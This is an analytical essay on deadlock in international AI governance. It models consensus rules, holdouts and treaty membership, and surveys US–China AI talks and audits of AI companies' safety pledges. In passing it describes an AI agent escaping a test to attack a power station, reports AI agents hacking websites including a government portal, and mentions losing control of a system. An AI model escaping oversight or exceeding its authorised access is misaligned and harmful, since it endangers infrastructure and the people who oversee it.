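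China offers help with technology, especially to poorer countries. Its plans include cooperation on safety, but the organisation has announced no binding safety rules for members. China's example shows that a state left out of one group can found another, and that governments seeking computing power may prefer the group with fewer requirements.

### How large a holdout the others can leave out

In the five-state example, leaving out A raises the strictest possible rule from 2 to 8. The gain depends on how much of the danger comes from A. Call A's share of the risk s, and suppose that a rule's benefit is its strictness multiplied by the share of risk it covers. The consensus rule covers everyone and scores 2. The rule among four scores 8(1 − s), so the four do better only if

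8(1 − s) > 2, or s < 75%.

If A causes half the risk, the smaller group scores 4 and should go ahead without A. If A causes 80 per cent of it, the group scores 1.6 and everyone would be safer with the weak rule.

The four would probably settle on a rule milder than 8, so the true limit is probably below 75 per cent. The milder their rule, the less important A has to be for going ahead without it to make sense.

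| Rule among the four | The four do better if A's share of the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 8 | 75% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |

The UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15. If risk were proportional to computing power, a group without the United States would score 2 with a rule of 8, the same as the weak rule, and less with any milder one. A group without China would score 6.8, and a group without either 0.8. The 2 and the 8 are invented, and risk does not follow computing power that closely, since a careless company with a small computer may be more dangerous than a careful one with a large one. The calculation still shows why many governments can go ahead on landmines without the United States but would achieve little by doing so on frontier AI.

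A strict rule may also drive activity towards the holdout, because AI companies, unlike armies, can move abroad, at least in part. Suppose A starts with half the risk, and companies that cause another 30 per cent move there to escape the rule. The four then cover only 20 per cent, and their score falls from 4 to 1.6.

Influence on the holdout, by contrast, favours going ahead. Suppose A causes 80 per cent of the risk and never joins, but the others' example leads it to behave as if it had accepted a rule of 1. That adds 0.8 to the group's 1.6, for a total of 2.4, which makes going ahead the better choice. A rule of 0.5 would be enough to break even, so supporters of a separate treaty need A to change its conduct only a little. This is their best argument, and it's why the American record on mines matters so much to them.

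### Why voluntary groups stay small

So far the four have stayed together after going ahead without A. The economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) how many countries will remain in a treaty if no authority can force them to stay.

A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each chooses how much effort to make, and each unit of effort gives every country one point, including the country that makes it. A country also loses points equal to half the square of its own effort. Alone, a country stops at an effort of 1, because beyond that it would lose more points than it gains. Members of a treaty count one another's gains too, so three members each make an effort of 3, and ten members each make an effort of 10. A country that leaves goes back to 1, and the remaining members reduce their effort because fewer members benefit.

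| Members | Points for each member | Points for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | – |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With all ten countries in the treaty, each gets 50 points instead of 9.5. But a country that leaves gets 81.5, because it benefits from the others' effort and avoids most of its own costs. Members keep leaving until three remain, when none of them would gain by leaving. Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately.

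The mine ban, with 160 members and a strict rule, seems to contradict him. But most of them had little need for mines, and giving them up mainly protected their own farmers and soldiers, so they had nothing to gain by leaving. Russia's neighbours left when they came to need mines. Safety rules for advanced AI seem closer to the model, because if a dangerous system could do damage everywhere, a country that shirks still benefits from everyone else's caution.

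In Barrett's model, countries can punish one that leaves only by doing less themselves. The economist William Nordhaus added a penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, countries that agree on a minimum carbon price charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that don't. He found no stable group that cut emissions much without the tariff, but with a small tariff, a large group was stable and made deep cuts. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at the highest price he tried, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every country in.

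The ten countries show the same pattern. Keeping all of them at an effort of 10 requires a penalty of 31.5 points, the difference between 81.5 and 50. If the treaty requires an effort of only 2, each member gets 18 points and a country that leaves gets 18.5 if the others stay, so a penalty of just over half a point keeps everyone in. All ten then do much better than countries in a strict three-member treaty with no penalty, which get 11.5 each. A group that can impose only small penalties should therefore require less effort than its members would like.

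### What an AI group could withhold

Another advantage of Nordhaus's tariff is that a small one costs the countries imposing it little and may even benefit them. An AI group needs a similar penalty, because nobody will believe the threat if the penalty hurts the group's members as much as the outsider.

| What outsiders would lose | Who could withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Can't be used against the United States; pushes China to make its own |
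| The right to sell AI services in members' markets | The EU and other large markets | Members lose access to good models, and the outsider can retaliate |
| Recognition of safety tests in every member country | Members of the testing network | Worth little while most countries require no tests |
| Investment | Banks and pension funds | Little effect on state-owned companies |

Chips are the strongest of these, but using them requires American consent. A group that included the United States could offer chips to governments that accepted safety duties and refuse them to the rest, but if the United States stayed out, the group could hardly penalise it by withholding chips that American companies design.

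Market access is the best lever against a holdout with large AI companies. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign firms that sell there, so an American developer can face European rules even if its government joins no agreement. But as Tanner and colleagues note, the EU has postponed the act's high-risk obligations by 16 months. If it delays enforcing its own law, it will probably be even slower to shut out foreign models to enforce an international one.

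Mutual recognition of safety tests is weaker at present but would be easy to start. Suppose ten countries each required a safety test and accepted tests done in any of the others. A company based in a member country would need one test instead of ten. This would give governments a reason to join without making them feel threatened, and the benefit would grow as more countries joined. The testing network has the expertise for this, but its members would first have to make the tests compulsory.

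A treaty's members would have the fewest ways to put pressure on outsiders over autonomous weapons. Investors could put pressure on Textron because it was a listed company with other business to protect. Russia's arms makers are mostly state-owned and already under Western sanctions, so treaty members could do little more to penalize them. They would have more influence over American, Israeli and Turkish manufacturers, which sell drones to many of the countries that voted for negotiations. If those countries refused to buy weapons that broke the new rule, a company could still make them for its own country's army but would lose export sales.

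## The case for an agreement among the leading AI powers first

A group of smaller states can do little to restrain a country that has most of the world's computing power for AI. Another approach starts with the United States and China, which settle a rule between themselves before the other governments join it.

The argument is that a wide forum can't settle what the two leading AI powers haven't settled between themselves. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) agree that competition between the two powers has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill, but they propose a different remedy.

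A numerical example shows why the rival's consent matters so much. Suppose a power that keeps a safety rule loses 4 points because its companies have to work more slowly, but makes itself and its rival 3 points safer each. If all the smaller states also keep the rule, each power gains another half a point. The table shows the result for one of the powers, A.

| Who keeps the rule | A's gain or loss |
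|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| A and the smaller states | −0.5 |
| A and its rival | +2 |
| Everyone | +2.5 |
| Everyone except A | +3.5 |

A leading AI power won't keep a rule if its rival doesn't, however many smaller states promise to. If both powers keep it, each gains even when no other state joins. But each would gain most by breaking the rule while everyone else kept it, so each needs a way to check on the other, which is no easier between two rivals than among 193 states.

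In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 governments signed within months, but France and China refused and later tested in the air.

### The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The best precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1965, while a committee of 18 states in Geneva was discussing such a treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft. Their main dispute was over an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. The two countries settled the dispute privately in late 1966. The United States gave up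 the plan, and the Soviet Union in effect tolerated the American bombs already stationed in allied countries.

On 24 August 1967 the two powers gave the committee separate but identical drafts. The drafts imposed far greater obligations on other countries than on the powers. The powers mainly had to promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. States without the weapons had to give up the option of building any, and would later have to accept inspections too. Over the next ten months those states bargained for something in return.

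| Matter | Drafts of August 1967 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament by the powers | A hope in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it and exchange information | Also a duty on countries that can help others to do so |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which members would decide on an extension |

Mexico had proposed making disarmament a duty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also promised to seek help from the Security Council for any member attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.

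The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. About 190 states eventually joined. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American and Soviet protection of their allies probably also helped keep the number low.

India, Brazil and France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If the Assembly had needed consensus, any of them could have blocked the text. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does require consensus, so Russia could block a US–China draft on autonomous weapons there.

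The other states had bargaining power over the NPT in 1968 because it was meant to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons and would have failed if they had stayed out. In the example above, the smaller states' caution is worth only half a point to each power, so neither would concede much to get it. The NPT is therefore a better model for a rule against the spread of dangerous AI, such as systems that could help terrorists build biological weapons, than for limits on what the two powers build themselves.

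### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included this point and a promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

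The promise probably required no change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It did not cover AI that warns of an attack or advises a leader on how to respond. It also did not lead the United States to support a wider rule. In December 2025, under Donald Trump, the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command systems.

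After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

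After the September summit in Washington, the United States and China both announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which gives November as the deadline for the next exchange. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports the matching announcement by China's foreign ministry. The White House also wrote that both governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

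An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and attacks a Chinese power station. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the United States, and a quick call could prevent it from retaliating. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the dialogue to cover the channel, human control and ways to evaluate advanced models before release. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

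Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the autonomous weapons conference was under way in Geneva. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

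The Chinese statements on AI were more general. Xi called on the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government also said that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi's call for action could cover weapons, but it does not mention an agreement on military operations, and the claim that there was one rests on Bessent's account.

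Neither government has explained how the military promise would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if China confirmed Bessent's wording, the promise would do little to restrict the weapons under discussion in Geneva. A general who orders an attack and releases 500 drones that choose their own targets has been involved in launching the operation, but the drones are still autonomous weapons.

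None of the steps that both governments have confirmed requires inspections. They can hold a dialogue, keep a telephone line open and promise human control of nuclear weapons without showing each other any AI models. A limit on training or deployment would be harder to agree on, because each government would want proof that the other was complying.

### Whose freedom a joint rule would protect

The two powers might also prefer rules that restrict everyone but them. The NPT's disarmament duty has no deadline, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads almost doubled between 1968 and 1986. A similar AI agreement might stop other countries from training powerful models while American and Chinese companies carried on.

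Trump's position gives some reason to expect this. On the day he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He may therefore see a deal with China as an alternative to wider rules. Tanner and colleagues report that a memorandum he had signed in June orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

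In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia agreed to discuss nuclear risks, called state consent a principle "of fundamental importance" and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its authority. AI is not among the points covered in News' account of the declaration, *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). Governments that unite in defence of state consent seem unlikely to design an AI treaty with strong outside enforcement.

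The excluded states may reject the agreement. India never joined the NPT, which it considered unfair because it permanently divided countries into those allowed to have nuclear weapons and those that were not. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and France and China joined only in 1992, although the treaty recognised both as nuclear powers.

For autonomous weapons, it is hard to choose which powers should agree first. The United States and China dominate advanced AI, but Russia has led the resistance in Geneva, and Israel and Türkiye also make military drones. A promise between Trump and Xi would bind none of these three. An agreement between the United States and China is more promising for the most advanced models, because it would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Each country also leads its own group of partners on AI and could urge them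 to join.

### Whether a crisis would move the powers

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the powers will act until the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. They give several reasons for the deadlock besides the rivalry between the United States and China. International institutions cannot enforce rules, and regulators have far less money than companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while an industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Regulators often have to rely on what developers tell them, and governments disagree about which evidence to trust.

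They think a crisis could break this deadlock, though they don't wish for one and stress that not every crisis leads to new rules. AI failures might freeze financial markets, for example, or people might lose control of a system. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and a government that had resisted cooperation might now want it.

The five-state example suggests why a brief shock might be enough. Suppose a crisis moves A's preferred strictness from 1 to 3. The strictest rule all five will accept then rises from 2 to 6. If they adopt a rule of 6 and A later goes back to wanting 1, the need for consensus would protect the stricter rule, because C, D and E would refuse to weaken it. A could still leave the treaty or ignore it.

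Wilkinson and colleagues examine three past crises. The first, the financial crisis of 2007–08, led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, and to Basel III, a set of tougher bank rules. Both grew out of existing institutions. The Basel Committee, which drafted those rules, had been meeting since the 1970s. It decides by consensus and cannot bind states, but most large economies wrote Basel III into their own laws. This supports the paper's claim that governments respond best to a crisis when they have institutions and experts ready.

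The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, including many in British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response as "networked" and credit the attack with strengthening national cyber authorities and helping to clarify what states should not do in cyberspace. But it did not break the deadlock at the UN, where the expert group on cyberspace ended without a report the following month.

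They cite COVID-19 as a warning against an "improvised" and disjointed response. World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. The United States took no part in the final deal, and the other members postponed the details of how countries would share virus samples and the resulting vaccines.

Three cases cannot show how often a crisis produces good rules, and these were chosen for their variety. The financial crisis is the most encouraging, but the large economies all wanted stable banks. In an AI crisis, one power might blame the other. Bessent already calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers are using them. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, the United States might respond with sanctions before it considered a treaty.

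In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. KJZZ links Trump's announcement of guardrails to growing technical outages in the United States, which led him to replace his cyber director. These events may have made him more willing to cooperate. But China had announced its dialogue with the United States in May, before the hacking became public, and the two governments have so far agreed mostly to keep talking.

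### Preparing rules before an accident

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now by drafting treaty texts in separate parts that states could adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also want governments to give their AI safety and security institutes money and formal powers to respond to a crisis, and to decide in advance which events would trigger those powers. Engineers would need tested ways to shut down a model or send out an urgent fix. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend private channels between officials and between experts, like those the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War.

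The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 is good evidence for preparing texts in advance. According to the paper, the accident led to binding agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. Within five months, states adopted one convention on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and another on providing help after one. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two previous years.

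Chernobyl also shows how governments can focus their rules on the most recent accident. The Soviet Union had been slow to warn its neighbours, and the first convention dealt with that failure. States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it left most detailed standards to each country. After an AI-driven market crash, governments might likewise agree on rules for trading systems and ignore models that could help someone make a virus.

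Acting quickly can also do harm. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. The resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used their new laws against peaceful opponents. A Security Council order on AI would bind all 193 UN members without their individual consent if none of the five permanent members vetoed it. It could bypass the deadlock in Geneva, but it would also let the powers impose a badly written rule on everyone else.

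A draft written in calmer times would reduce that danger, though the powers may not agree in advance on its red lines, for the same reasons they disagree now. Experts and smaller states could still prepare alternatives without the powers' consent. The drafters could make emergency rules expire after three years unless states renewed them. Governments could then correct a hasty text, but if renewal needed consensus, A could end a good rule by waiting for the crisis to fade and then blocking renewal.

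## What the evidence says on three points in dispute

The arguments for the different ways out of deadlock depend on three disputed questions: whether weak texts come from the consensus rule or from what states want, whether a demanding rule can have many members, and whether anyone keeps a promise that no court enforces. Researchers have tested all three, but the evidence on the first two comes almost entirely from outside AI.

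### The consensus rule or the interests behind it

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change the decision rule and keep everything else the same, as Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg did in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013). Groups of three had to divide a sum of money, some by majority vote and others by unanimity. One member proposed a division and the group voted. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and they tried again.

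Suppose three players are dividing a sum that starts at 100 and shrinks by a tenth each time a proposal fails. A player who rejects the first offer can expect about a third of the remaining 90, so an offer of 30 should be enough to win a vote. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, and can offer one player 30, give the other nothing and keep 70. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer both players 30 and keeps 40. In theory, the first proposal passes under either rule, but in the experiment, proposals failed more often under unanimity, and those groups lost more money through delay.

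Miller and Vanberg compared groups of three and seven in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2015). First proposals failed more often in the larger groups and under unanimity. Many participants refused anything less than an equal share, and proposers in large groups asked for more than that.

The number of parties who have to agree also matters by itself. If each accepts an offer 80 per cent of the time, a proposer who needs one partner succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and one who needs six succeeds 26 per cent of the time. In the CCW, a proposer needs 127 others. Even if each were 99 per cent likely to accept, the text would pass only 28 per cent of the time. The real odds are better because governments don't decide independently, and many small states follow their allies.

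The decision rule also affects who gains. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, gave three players different payoffs if the talks broke down. In their theory, a good fallback helps a player under unanimity, because the others have to match it. Under majority rule it can hurt the player, because the others may leave out someone who would need too large a share to agree. The experiments supported several of these predictions but not all. A state that already builds autonomous weapons has a good fallback, so it has reason to prefer a forum that decides by consensus.

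These results apply only in part to AI talks. The participants divided a fixed sum, so they never had to choose between a strict rule and a weak one, and they had no parliament at home to persuade. The experiments are good evidence that a unanimity rule causes delay and rewards whoever can do without an agreement, but they don't test whether it weakens the text of an agreement.

An experiment in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) comes closer. Players in groups of four could contribute tokens to a project that benefited all four. Before contributing, they chose whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute everything they had. Those who joined then voted on whether to set it up, and a single "no" blocked it.

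In one version, each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If each player starts with 20 tokens and nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If three contribute everything and the fourth stays out, the three get 24 each and the outsider gets 44. These figures leave out the small cost of running the institution. The three still do better than with no institution, so selfish players should go ahead without the fourth.

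The groups of four usually set up the institution only when all four members had joined, and often voted it down when someone would benefit without joining. Groups that could form an institution still cooperated more and earned more than groups that could not.

Unanimous consent therefore produced the strictest rule available, at least among people with identical interests. That counts against the idea that the consensus rule weakens texts by itself. The result is less encouraging for going ahead without an objecting state, because players gave up money to avoid letting one person benefit at their expense. A parliament might likewise reject an agreement that restricted its own AI companies while a rival's companies carried on.

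Trade talks show that a consensus forum of very unequal states can also adopt demanding rules. Richard Steinberg, a former US trade lawyer, used interviews and negotiating records to study how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor made decisions (*In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, 2002). Although every member had the formal right to block decisions, he argues that a round began with an agenda broad enough to interest nearly everyone and ended with a text that mostly suited the United States and the European Community.

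The Uruguay Round ended that way. The two powers joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Developing countries still had the right to block, but to avoid that loss they accepted the package, including patent rules that many of them had opposed. Those rules required India, for example, to start granting patents on medicines themselves.

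Steinberg studied one organisation, and his method can't isolate the effect of the consensus rule, but his account fits the experiments on fallbacks. Consensus favoured the states that had the least to lose if talks failed, and in trade those states wanted stricter rules. In the autonomous weapons talks, the United States and Russia also have little to lose from failure, but they want weaker rules or none. The same procedure can produce a strict text or a weak one, depending on what the strongest members want.

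In real forums, too, results have changed while the rule stayed the same. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, has always decided by consensus. Its members updated their control lists for years, but Wasil and colleagues record that other governments later accused Russia of blocking updates. Something other than the rule must have changed, most obviously Russia's relations with the West.

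Evidence from the European Union suggests the opposite. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, found that laws passed faster where ministers could decide by majority. But faster passage doesn't show that the laws were stricter. Governments also chose which subjects to open to majority votes, and may have started with less sensitive ones, where laws might have passed faster anyway.

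In the five-state example, the decision rule and the states' interests matter equally. A majority vote would produce a strictness of 6, the level the middle state wants. Consensus could produce the same strictness if state A came to want 3, as in the crisis example. For autonomous weapons, where 98 states said they wanted a binding instrument and a few refused, the consensus rule seems to explain much of the result. It explains less about the AI summits, where the texts were weak even though nobody had a veto.

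The best test of whether the consensus rule weakens texts would be a negotiation in the UN General Assembly decided by majority vote. Researchers could compare its text, paragraph by paragraph, with the one that the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026. Most of the governments would be the same, so a much stricter Assembly text would be evidence that the consensus rule had weakened the CCW text. If the Assembly's text were just as weak, the rule would be a poor explanation for that weakness.

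### Depth against membership

States keep most of their treaty promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that when states break them, the usual causes are unclear wording and a lack of money or skill, so penalties are rarely the right response. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties were kept because they required little more than states would have done anyway. The three argued that a treaty that requires more of its members also gives them more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

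In the ten-country example, the undemanding treaty needed only a tiny penalty to keep every country in. A researcher who looked only at that treaty would see perfect compliance and might conclude that penalties hardly matter.

Countries can comply with a treaty without the treaty changing what they do. In a 1985 treaty signed in Helsinki, European governments and Canada agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. All 21 parties met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) compared countries that ratified with countries that did not, allowing for the reasons some had ratified, and found no effect of the treaty itself. The countries that joined were mostly ones whose emissions were going to fall anyway.

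Researchers have had the same argument about members of the International Monetary Fund that formally promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments were less likely to impose restrictions if they had made this promise. Jana von Stein reanalysed the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and attributed much of the difference to the kind of country that makes the promise. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched similar countries and still found some effect. Even with decades of data, it is hard to tell how much a treaty changed its members' behaviour.

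The claim that deeper agreements attract fewer members is separate from the claim about compliance. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended starting with the keenest states and admitting others gradually. If C, D and E, who want strictnesses of 6, 7 and 8, form a club that decides by majority, they adopt 7. B wants 4 but prefers 7 to no rule, so it joins. Only B and C would then vote to relax the rule, and two of four is not a majority, so it stays at 7. If all five states had started together under consensus, the strictness would have been 2.

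A would still stay out, because it prefers no rule to anything above 2. If A later wanted 4, it would join too, and A, B and C could then outvote the others and lower the rule to 6. So the founders have to be careful about whom they admit and when. This is a model rather than a test, and its best-known illustration, the European Union, offered new members a rich market that an AI club might not have.

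The earlier model produces a trade-off because it assumes that every member has to accept the same level. Michael Gilligan challenged that assumption in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). If each member can accept a different level, a reluctant member no longer lowers the rule for the others. The five states could promise 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, an average of 5.2, without leaving any out.

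Gilligan's logic is right, but it doesn't guarantee deep commitments. If each state promises only what it already planned, the average commitment looks impressive but no state changes what it does. Rivals may also refuse duties that their competitors escape, as in the inspection example. Setting different levels of commitment therefore works better for problems such as local pollution, where a country gains from its own efforts, than for a race to build advanced AI.

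Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker (2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They broke depth down into the features of a treaty that negotiators can choose:

| Feature of the treaty | Effect on how many states joined |
|---|---|
| Specific obligations | Fewer joined |
| Monitoring and enforcement | No clear effect |
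| Help with money or technology | Substantially more joined |
| A procedure for settling disputes | More tended to join |

The results suggest that negotiators don't always have to weaken a treaty to make it popular, and that offering help may offset some of the drawbacks of precise duties. They also support the case for offering access to computing power in exchange for consent.

These findings do not show that states would accept inspections of AI laboratories. Monitoring in environmental treaties often means that a government reports on itself. Negotiators also tend to drop a monitoring clause when important states object, so the treaties that contain one may be those where few states opposed it. The study also counts all members equally, so it can't show whether the states that matter most joined.

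A treaty can combine wide membership with a strict rule, at least on paper. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has almost universal membership, but its members got both by giving up inspections and any other way to check compliance. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme while it was a party, and Wasil and colleagues note that the programme was exposed by defectors rather than through the convention.

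A much larger review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), gives some support to the view that strict treaties need penalties. It covered 224 studies of treaties in many fields and found that agreements on trade and finance usually worked, while most others did not. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to improve the others. However, few of the studies dealt with weapons.

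The Council of Europe's AI convention will offer a test once it enters into force, because its options for private companies are the kind of flexibility Gilligan had in mind. Researchers would have to record how governments oversee AI now, before the convention binds anyone, and later compare members with similar countries that stay out. Without that baseline, they will face the same problem as with sulphur.

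### Whether companies keep their AI pledges

The evidence on non-binding promises comes from AI companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting the weights of unreleased models.

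Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The first seven companies to join averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent.

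Companies scored highest on promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the American AI safety institute.

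Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The text lists Palantir among the zeros but a table gives it full marks, which accounts for the whole difference. Both averages are poor, although it can be sensible for companies to keep their security measures secret.

The audit's main weakness is that Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may have kept a promise privately and still scored zero. The questions also left room for judgement, and the two people who scored each company agreed at first on only 76 per cent of the 480 answers. The audit had no baseline either, so it can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise.

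The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Twenty companies eventually signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight still had no framework in November 2025. The eight included Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute (a research centre in Abu Dhabi) and all three Chinese signatories.

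Some of the 12 that did publish might have done so anyway. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted such frameworks before the summit. Nine of the other 17 signatories published one, and laws then on the way in Europe and California may have pushed some of them to do so.

A company can also publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

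Companies often scored lowest on the parts that would let an outsider catch them breaking a commitment. They wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and several measured their risk against what competitors were doing. If each company may take as much risk as the others, the industry can relax its standards without any company breaking a commitment.

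Stelling and colleagues rated the companies' frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They work for SaferAI, a research group that helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had promised to share test results. The model's cyber abilities exceeded limits in the draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained those limits.

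The newest audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for its safety framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Signed; framework published |
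| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed; framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed; framework published |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Signed; framework published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | D− | Signed; no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | F | D | Signed; framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed; no framework |

The two companies that signed in Seoul but published nothing got the same framework grades as the two that never signed. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but there is no sign that signing alone made a difference.

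The most important finding, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These are the four companies with the best overall grades. They may not have broken the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. But a promise does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive, and these companies are reasoning like a state that won't restrain itself unless its rival does.

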